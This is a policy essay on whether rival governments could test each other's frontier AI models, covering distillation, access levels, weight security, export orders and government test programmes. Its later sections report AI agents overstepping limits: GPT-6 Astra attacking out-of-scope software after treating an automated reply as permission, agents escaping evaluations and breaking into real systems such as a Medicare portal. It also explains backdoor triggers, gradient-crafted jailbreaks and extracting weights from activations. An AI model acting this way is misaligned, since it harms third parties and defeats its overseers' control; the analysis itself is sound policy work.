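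More recent work has focused on hidden reasoning, the working text that many companies withhold or summarise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, reports that operators had been trying since early July to make the company's models reveal this text. The operators had not broken its encryption or entered a database.

According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, an academic group including the University of Tübingen recovered hidden reasoning from American models, and the companies have since changed their systems to prevent it. The group also put 90 questions to several open-weight models. For some prompts, Kimi K3 wrote text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers said this "cannot causally establish distillation". Inkling and a DeepSeek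 model showed no such similarity to the Claude model.

Hidden reasoning is more valuable to a rival than the size of a layer, because it shows how the model breaks a problem into steps and the rival can train its own model on it directly. It doesn't reveal the developer's training data or methods. A rival that can only ask questions will generally find it easier to copy a model's behavior than to learn how the developer produced it.

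### Released and unreleased models

Testing a released model gives a rival little that it can't already get. If Anthropic's figures are right, DeepSeek was collecting about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, so it could have collected the hypothetical test's 100,000 exchanges in less than three hours. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, enough to collect them in about 50 minutes. Rivals also turn to new models quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

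American trade secret law suggests a similar line. LawAI, a research institute, points out that a company will struggle to claim a model's ordinary answers as a secret when anyone with an account can see them. It would have a stronger claim for full hidden reasoning or the probabilities of individual tokens. A testing agreement for released models could use the same boundary, letting testers see only what customers see.

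Anthropic says all the copying campaigns it detected after February targeted generally available models, and that it has observed no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. It may have missed some. But if the strongest models have so far escaped copying because outsiders can't reach them, mutual testing would remove that protection, and the test transcripts might be the only ones the rival had.

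These transcripts, like a leader's other secrets, lose value with time. They are worth little if the model goes on sale a week after the test, and much more if the developer holds it back for six months and no other model matches it in that time. But the models that developers hold back tend to be the dangerous ones, such as Mythos, that the other government most wants to test.

Safeguards can keep some abilities out of reach even after a model's release. Anthropic describes how Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, tried to distil the cyber abilities of Fable, which was on general sale. Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to other models that it considered less protected. A version of Fable without safeguards would have given Zhipu what it could not get as a customer. The release date is therefore only a rough guide for an owner deciding what to allow, and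 whether the public can already use the ability is a better one.

### What protection costs the test

The simplest protection is a cap on queries, but it quickly weakens the test. If 300 harmless replies put the failure rate below about 1%, then 100,000 put it below about 0.003%, while a cap of 1,000 allows only a claim of about 0.3%. Even that cap would let a tester collect as many transcripts as Muennighoff and colleagues needed, if they were well chosen.

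Cutting repeats rather than tasks also weakens the test, because rare failures become easier to miss. If a model gives forbidden help on a certain task in 5% of attempts, ten runs have a 40% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), while a single run has a 5% chance. Allowing many repeats of fewer tasks might make more sense, because a student model learns less from a tenth answer to the same question than from an answer to a new one. But then whole kinds of prompt would go untested.

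Hiding the model's reasoning withholds the most useful training material without limiting the number of queries, but it also deprives the tester of evidence. A model's reasoning might include a way to grow a pathogen that the model then withholds from its answer, and a tester who saw only the answer would miss it. The reasoning may also show that the model is behaving differently because it has detected the test. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. Customers might accept a summary as a compromise, but a rival government would have to trust the other side's system to leave nothing important out.

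Companies also guard against distillation by altering their models' answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the American agencies suggest that providers vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. They also say companies should tell outside evaluators when a model changes. Secret alterations would defeat the purpose of a test between rivals, because the tester would not be measuring the model covered by the agreement. If the tester discovered them, it could not tell whether the owner was guarding against distillation or hiding a violation.

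Supervised sessions look more promising for unreleased models. The testers would work at the owner's site, on the owner's computers, and leave the transcripts behind. Distillation needs exact text in large quantities, and testers couldn't memorise 100,000 transcripts. They would still remember what the model could do and perhaps a few clever solutions, but those would be of little use for training a rival's model.

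If people had to read every answer, ten graders each reading six transcripts an hour would need about 208 eight-hour days for the invented test. Software could grade most of the answers, but the testers would have to bring it to the owner's site, where the owner might study it. The owner would also see the tasks and could train its next model to pass them. If the testers found a forbidden answer, the proof would be on the computers of the state they were accusing. The two sides could keep a sealed copy of the answers under joint lock, to be opened only in a dispute. The owner would be even better protected if only a pass or fail left the room, but a tester who couldn't take the answers home would struggle to convince its own government that a pass was genuine.

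## What deeper access gives away

A tester who sees only a model's answers can't be sure what the model can do. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a poor answer may only mean that the prompt was bad. Testers who want to settle such doubts ask for deeper access, ranging from a version with the safeguards off to the weights themselves. Each level of deeper access improves the test but also gives away something that ordinary queries would not.

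### What queries miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for deeper access. It uses "black-box access" to mean query access, and compares this to judging a piece of software without being able to read or change its code. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a failure exists by finding it, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without assumptions about the inputs they never tried.

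Query-only testing leaves room for a rival state to cheat. Suppose a government has a developer train a model to help with weapons only if the prompt contains a secret password of 12 letters and digits. The model would refuse any such request without the password. There are 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible passwords, so a tester trying a million a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all. Engineers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor, and Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that queries do not reliably find.

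Testers can misjudge a model even when its owner is honest. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with clearer instructions, tools or more time, so weak prompting can make it look safer than it is. A model may also respond differently to prompts that look like test questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

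Even after long testing, Anthropic and the American government disagreed about what an attacker could get out of the company's Fable 5 model, whose safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the model's release. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of cyber tasks. Soon after the release, researchers reported a way around the safeguards, and the American government barred all foreigners from using the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

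*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the merits of queries. It treats them as the minimum for a useful audit, and points out that they faithfully show how the system would behave in practice and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This argument is good if an agreement covers only what customers can get and the owner has no reason to deceive, but it is weaker if the testers fear what the owner's government could do with the model in private.

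Much of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' survey comes from models that are several generations old, and they admit that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. They argue convincingly that queries can't rule out a hidden ability, but it is much less certain that deeper access can.

### A version with the safeguards off

Testing a version without safeguards removes most of the doubt about whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. If that version can't explain how to grow a pathogen, the version with safeguards almost certainly can't either, unless somebody has planted a backdoor. But the tester has to use the ability to measure it, so a rival state's testers would see any instructions the model produced.

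Suppose the testers give the model 200 widely used programs, and it finds a serious, previously unknown flaw in ten of them. The testers have measured its skill, but they also have ten new ways to break into computers around the world, including the owner's. The owner could insist on programs written for the test, with planted flaws that exist nowhere else. This would protect the owner well, but it might mismeasure the model's skill, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

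Biology is more difficult because a correct method for making a pathogen more dangerous still works after the test, whereas a software company can repair a flaw. The two sides could agree to use a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with, but they would then have to argue about whether success with it predicts success with the pathogen. Some developers already give versions of their models with fewer safeguards to friendly governments, but those governments have much less reason to misuse what they see than a rival would.

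### Reasoning, internal activity and records

A model's written reasoning is valuable training material for a rival, but it is imperfect evidence of how the model makes decisions. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. A careful tester would therefore also want to see the model's internal activity.

A model's internal activity can provide evidence that it lacks certain knowledge or tendencies, which its answers can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If a program trained on recordings of the model's internal activity can't tell whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is fairly strong evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. Weapons inspectors could try a similar test with descriptions of a harmless strain and a dangerous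 one. If nothing inside the model distinguishes them, the model probably lacks the knowledge to turn the harmless strain into the dangerous one.

Access to a model's internals also helps testers find prompts that break its safeguards. They can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and keep the changes that raise it. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. But a rival can get part of this benefit without that access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had developed on open models and then tried on the closed ones. Testers could prepare prompts this way at home and use them in an ordinary query test, without the owner exposing any more secrets.

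Recording internal activity exposes the model's design and possibly the weights themselves. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a grid of weights W to get a new list:

y = Wx

If the lists have n numbers each, a tester who sees both x and y for n independent examples can solve for the whole grid. With n = 20,000, the tester could work out 400 million weights from about 20,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Rounding errors would complicate this in practice, but Carlini and colleagues used similar algebra to recover a model's final layer. Casper and colleagues warn of a similar risk in sharing the products of weights and internal activity, although they think sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections, but two rival governments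 would first have to agree on who that should be.

Testers may also ask for records, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, to help them decide where to look. If the developer's tests found a weakness in chemistry, for instance, outside testers can start there. But the records also directly describe the methods a rival would like to copy, and people can remember those methods after they leave. According to a RAND report, what it calls algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

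### Permission to retrain

Retraining a model helps a tester tell whether it can't do something or has learned to refuse. Developers try to remove harmful abilities through further training, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. If a few dozen examples are enough to bring an ability back, the model had most of it all along. OpenAI has let customers retrain GPT-3.5 remotely through its own service.

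The results of retraining a model are easy to dispute. If testers train a model on detailed laboratory instructions and it then gives such instructions, the owner can say that the testers taught it to. A sensible check would be to use the same examples to retrain an older model that both sides agree is harmless. If the older model improves as much as the new one, the result came from the examples.

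Retraining also shows a rival what the model could be trained to do. The testers might produce a better hacking tool than the owner has ever built, and learn which examples they needed to build it. If the retrained model stays on the owner's machines, they can't take it home, but they can try the same training on their own models. They would have to put their training examples on the owner's machines, though, and a government might hesitate to do this with examples drawn from its own weapons research.

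### The weights, and who can protect them

Testers who held the weights could run any test without showing the owner their questions, but the owner could never get the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

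*AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model, and that theft by an adversary could erase a technological advantage of potentially years. Years seems too long for most abilities, since Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four months behind the frontier.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

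| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups carrying out standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do. It offers the levels as a guide rather than a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early attempt to turn the highest level into requirements. It cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified material and for blocking stray electronic signals.

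Companies do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This is one person's impression, but it fits the view in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) that protecting weights against the strongest adversaries remains one of the hardest problems in AI security.

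If the estimate is roughly right, most laboratories are still working towards protection against criminals and their own employees. A mutual testing agreement would let in people working for one of the world's most capable states, which would plausibly count stealing a frontier model among its top priorities.

### Visitors, devices and connections

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and testers could make several of them easier. One is using access that the organisation has approved, which a visiting tester would have. Others are planting small devices, eavesdropping, and picking up signals that computers give off as they work. Even a visitor's phone charger is a risk, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

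Staff would also be at risk. Testers who spend weeks at a laboratory learn who has access to the weights, who is unhappy and who is short of money. A rival state could use this to choose targets for bribery and extortion, which are both on RAND's list of attack methods. Knowing the names of insiders could also make them easier to hack. The blog ailabwatch criticised Anthropic's security commitments for making an exception for many insiders, on the ground that many outside attackers can hack an insider.

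Casper and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements and on-site testing could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the risk that employees already pose. They note that AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers, who know more than an auditor would. This is reasonable for an auditor who lives under the same laws as the company. But a rival government's tester may have been ordered to spy, and can go home beyond the reach of the courts in the company's country.

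Remote testing keeps visitors away from the building but requires an outside connection to the machines that run an unreleased model. At SL4, RAND recommends isolating the weights and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Such a limit suits query tests well. If each of the 100,000 transcripts from the earlier example took up 10 kilobytes, the whole test would produce one gigabyte. If the owner capped the total output at that amount, a thief who took over the connection would get at most 0.1% of the weights of a one-terabyte model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

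The limit stops working once testers are allowed to record internal activity. A model with 100 layers that each output 20,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, produces four megabytes of activity per token. At that rate, 250 answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce a terabyte, and a device that let that much data out would let out enough to copy the model.

A separate test site would keep foreign visitors away from the main laboratory, but it would create another copy of the weights to guard. RAND advises keeping copies on as few systems as possible.

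### What a bare result reveals

Testing gives away information about a model's abilities even if nobody copies anything and the rival learns only whether the model passed or failed. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner's newest model can break into well-defended networks by itself. The model fails the test if the test detects this ability, which happens 90% of the time if the model has it and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The rival should then raise its estimate to 89% after a fail (0.27 ÷ 0.305) or lower it to 4% after a pass (0.03 ÷ 0.695).

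Both answers are useful to the rival's military planners. They learn from a fail that their networks need urgent work, and from a pass that they can spend the money elsewhere and perhaps that the owner is further behind than it claims. If the two sides repeat the test with every new model, the rival will also see how fast the owner is improving. Scores would reveal more, so an owner would prefer a single threshold, set high enough that most models pass and the rival learns little from each one.

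A test can also expose weaknesses in the tester's own systems. If the testers bring a copy of the software that runs their country's power grid and the model breaks into it, they learn what to repair. The repair could deprive the owner's intelligence agencies of a flaw they might have hoped to exploit. But if the owner is monitoring the session, it also sees the flaw and could attack before the testers' government finishes the repairs. The testers would therefore be safer not bringing their real grid software, although it is the system they most want to test.

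### The tester's own secrets

The test questions themselves can be secret. A government that once ran a biological weapons programme, or has studied other countries' programmes, knows at which steps most people who try to make such weapons fail. Its best questions would be about those steps, and another state's scientists could learn from the questions which steps are hardest. A set of questions that concentrated on one pathogen would suggest that the tester's intelligence services were worried about it. A government that withheld its best questions for these reasons would get a worse test, and would be most likely to miss the abilities it had most reason to fear.

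An owner that has seen the questions can train its next model to pass them, so testers would want a large secret collection and would use only part of it each time. Suppose they have 10,000 questions and draw 500 at random for each test. After ten tests the owner would have seen about 40% of the collection (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and after twenty about 64%. To keep the whole collection secret, the testers would have to replace the 500 used questions after every test, and they would need specialists with security clearances to write the sensitive ones.

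The simplest way for the owner to catch testers misusing a model with its safeguards off is to record every query, but the record would also show the owner everything they asked. Without a record, the owner has to trust the testers with its most dangerous model. Protected hardware might hide the questions from the owner and the weights from the testers, if both governments trusted the hardware.

### The American order of June 2026

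The United States has already treated foreigners' use of a model as a security threat. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans so quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

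In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters account in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order came after Amazon warned about the reported way around Fable's safeguards. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

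The restrictions lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. On June 30 he lifted the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed beforehand to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

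The June order took a new legal position by treating a foreigner's queries as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously held, in three published opinions, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked what evidence the order was based on and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

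The rules have since loosened in one respect. In January 2025 the Biden administration added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration said it would not enforce this control. The chip rule of November 2026 formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was separate from the power over military intelligence users that Lutnick invoked in June.

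The June order no longer blocks Chinese testers, but the department could issue another within a day, and the June order's stated reason would apply to Chinese government testers more than to almost any other users. Testing in the United States would not avoid the problem, because the June order also covered foreigners inside the country. A testing agreement would therefore need explicit permission from Washington. Lutnick's letter of June 26 offers a model, since it exempted a named list of approved organisations. But he reserved the right to change the list at any time, and a Chinese government that had opened its own laboratories in exchange would want a firmer commitment.

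Beijing may impose similar limits. MacCarthy wrote in July, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users because it, too, feared that its rival would use them to attack its networks. If it does, American testers will lose the free access to published weights they have now and will also need an exemption from China.

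## How governments test frontier models now

American developers already give their own government much of the access that a Chinese tester would ask for. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

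Under the agreements, CAISI tests models before release and can test them again afterward. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which is the fourth of the seven levels of access. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI did not say in its announcement where the models run or whether it ever holds a developer's weights.

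CAISI also wants the agreements to help the government understand international competition in AI. A Chinese office testing American models would want its tests to serve the same purpose.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the office has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and recently asked its officials to report informally to the White House. The office has also stopped publishing its research, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report from June that administration officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that politics could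 alter or suppress its findings. Beijing would have even more reason to worry about this if the office tested Chinese models under an agreement.

### The framework of August 2026

An executive order of June 2, 2026 required agencies to draw up a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, and the White House finished it in August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to set rules for government access up to 30 days before a model's release, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and theft or leaks by insiders.

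The Next Web reports that the White House's framework for testing AI models is unclassified but not public, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. No published text was known by early December.

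The framework was also still voluntary in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on November 10 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30.

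Secret thresholds can work when a government tests models from a company under its authority, because the company mainly needs to know whether its model is a problem. Two rival states would need shared tests, so Washington would have to declassify some of its own or write new ones. Washington is also far from treating China as a testing partner. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government, even an ally, would count as a "trusted partner" with early access.

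### What developers accept at home

Chinese regulators have broad powers to inspect, at least on paper. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company under inspection must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give the inspectors technical help. The inspectors have to keep trade secrets confidential.

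These are some of the records a foreign rival would most like to see. But the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, which are the hardest case for a treaty. The measures show that Beijing has already made companies answer to inspectors about their methods. They are much weaker evidence that it would let Americans inspect them, since a Chinese regulator has no wish to pass those methods to an American competitor.

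American developers have recently offered outsiders more access than the agreements with CAISI require. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a dangerous ability during training, well before a test in the last 30 days would find it. On December 3, six American companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

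The same companies would not necessarily accept foreign inspectors. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit private evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. They would have no such control over a rival state's testers. If Washington turned away a Chinese tester, Beijing would ask what the tester had been about to find, whereas few people would notice if Anthropic replaced one private evaluator with another.

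### British tests of American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the nearest example of one state testing another's models, although Britain and the United States are close allies. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

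AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what access a British tester gets today. OpenAI let the institute test the model before its public release, with its cyber classifiers (filters meant to block hacking) turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would attack outside software when told only to complete a hacking exercise. Other AI models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer.

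GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even though it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers must therefore have seen at least some of this reasoning, which is part of the fifth level of access.

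AISI published these rates with a technical report and a warning that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The result was awkward for OpenAI, and a rival state's tester with the same result could publish it to embarrass an American company, or keep it private and use it in bargaining.

In December the institute published the results of a harder test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with their cyber safeguards disabled. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

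The network was easier to break into than it should have been. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, and the network had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A governmental red line on hacking would face the same problem, because the model's owner could blame a failed test on a badly built network. The two sides would need to agree in advance how realistic the network had to be.

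It is hard to tell how much AISI kept back. In its blog post on the test, quoted by Engadget, AISI wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". The more natural reading, and Engadget's, is that the test measured the least the models can do, but the phrase could also mean that AISI has unpublished results. In either case, the public sees only what AISI chooses to release, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review the network's design. Washington can accept this arrangement because GCHQ is a close partner of its own agencies, but it would hardly accept a similar role for Chinese intelligence.

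The test also produced a lot of text. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, so 12 runs of that length would use about 880 million. The model probably read or reread much of this text rather than writing it. Even so, the records would show step by step how a leading model works through a long and difficult task, and a rival's developers would like to train on them. Limiting a test to a dozen tasks would therefore protect the owner much less than one might expect.

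Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that allies' access to frontier models varies enormously between countries, companies and bilateral deals, with no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Access also depends on the US government's permission. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, which as worded included British officials, though AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July.

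### Why owners tolerate these tests

Several things limit the damage that American or British testers could do, and a rival state could supply few of them.

The most important safeguard is a shared legal system, under which an American official who sold a developer's secrets could go to prison. British testers are outside that system, but Britain relies on the United States for much of its intelligence and defence, and a theft would put that at risk for the sake of one model. China has no such alliance to lose, but it could let Americans test its models in return. A Chinese tester who broke the rules would then endanger China's access to American models and invite American testers to do the same. This would restrain China only while it valued future tests more than what it could take during the current one.

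Security clearances help within one government or a close alliance. An owner knows that investigators have looked into a cleared tester's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the November bill, argues that outside testing organisations can't replace government reviews partly because they lack clearances, MeriTalk reports. China could vet its testers just as thoroughly, but that would only establish their loyalty to Beijing.

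A rival could sign the same contracts on confidentiality and intellectual property, but they would be hard to enforce. An American company that suspected a breach would be unlikely to win damages from the Chinese government in a Chinese court, and might not win them in an American court either. In practice the penalty would be the end of the agreement, and the rival would already have the information by then.

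Developers also benefit from being tested. CAISI says its work leads to voluntary improvements in products, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A rival's testers could also find real flaws, and the owner would benefit if they reported everything. But they would have an obvious reason to report the minor flaws and keep the most useful ones for their own intelligence service.

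An American developer can still withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. This gives CAISI a reason to be careful, because a serious leak could lead the whole industry to stop cooperating. A treaty could include a right to withdraw, but using it would look like an admission that the model's owner had something to hide. Companies might not have that choice, since their government would have made the commitment. They may also lose it at home if Congress makes reviews mandatory.

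A rival state could meet only some of these conditions. It could sign contracts with the same wording, offer some useful findings and agree to a right of withdrawal, but it could not provide a common court, trusted security clearances or an alliance. A mutual testing agreement would therefore have to rely much more on limiting what testers can take away than present arrangements do.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

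American and British officials already test Chinese models without needing the developers' permission, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

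In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis comparing the hacking abilities of open and closed models (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can follow its rival's progress quite closely without any agreement, as long as the rival keeps publishing its models.

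Testers who have a model's weights on their own machines can run any test they like, and no contract limits what they publish. In July, after the reported instruction to pause public reports, CAISI and its British counterpart still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model.

That model was Kimi K3, and testing it partly showed how much harder the testers' work would be if China stopped publishing weights. Moonshot released K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The testers published their first results on July 23, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks. That made the estimate less certain than those for other models.

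The assessment was still informative. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the most capable American models 28.5. On the benchmark, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about half the tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the testers did not need Moonshot to switch them off. With a better-protected Chinese model, they would not have known whether it was refusing a task or unable to do it.

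TechInformed reports that Moonshot did later release the weights, under a custom licence. Since then, anyone has been able to test K3 more thoroughly.

China has less access to American models than the United States has to Chinese ones. It can download American open-weight models, but the strongest American models are closed. A mutual testing agreement made today would therefore give Beijing more new access than Washington. An American negotiator might understandably want something else in return, such as more information about Chinese military AI, or not bother to negotiate at all.

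This would change if China closed its best models, which MacCarthy wrote in July it was beginning to do. The two governments would then have similar things to offer each other, making a bargain more plausible. Without one, however, their rivalry would be more dangerous because each would be guessing what the other's strongest models could do. American officials who want to keep easy access to Chinese models for testing benefit if China continues to publish them, even though publication also spreads the models' abilities to everyone else.

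Even now, an American tester who finds nothing forbidden in Kimi K3 has learned little about an unreleased model on Moonshot's own machines.

### Accidents during tests

In 2026, models under test repeatedly acted against real organisations. The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's own evaluations. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files.

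The British institute, AISI, also had an accident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models, during which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Judging by the report's figures, it took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, as was then common practice. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. Staff discovered the incident three days after the activity began and contained it within about an hour.

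If Chinese testers were running an American model and it broke into an American water company's network while trying to finish its task, American investigators would see an intrusion from Chinese government computers, perhaps with false identities and software that hid its origin, as in the British case. They would probably suspect espionage. The testers could reply that the model had acted by itself, but spies would say the same thing.

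If the model broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might in turn suspect that the Americans had trained it to do so as soon as it detected a Chinese network. Querying the model can't rule out such a hidden trigger. In a test between allies, neither side has much reason to consider this possibility.

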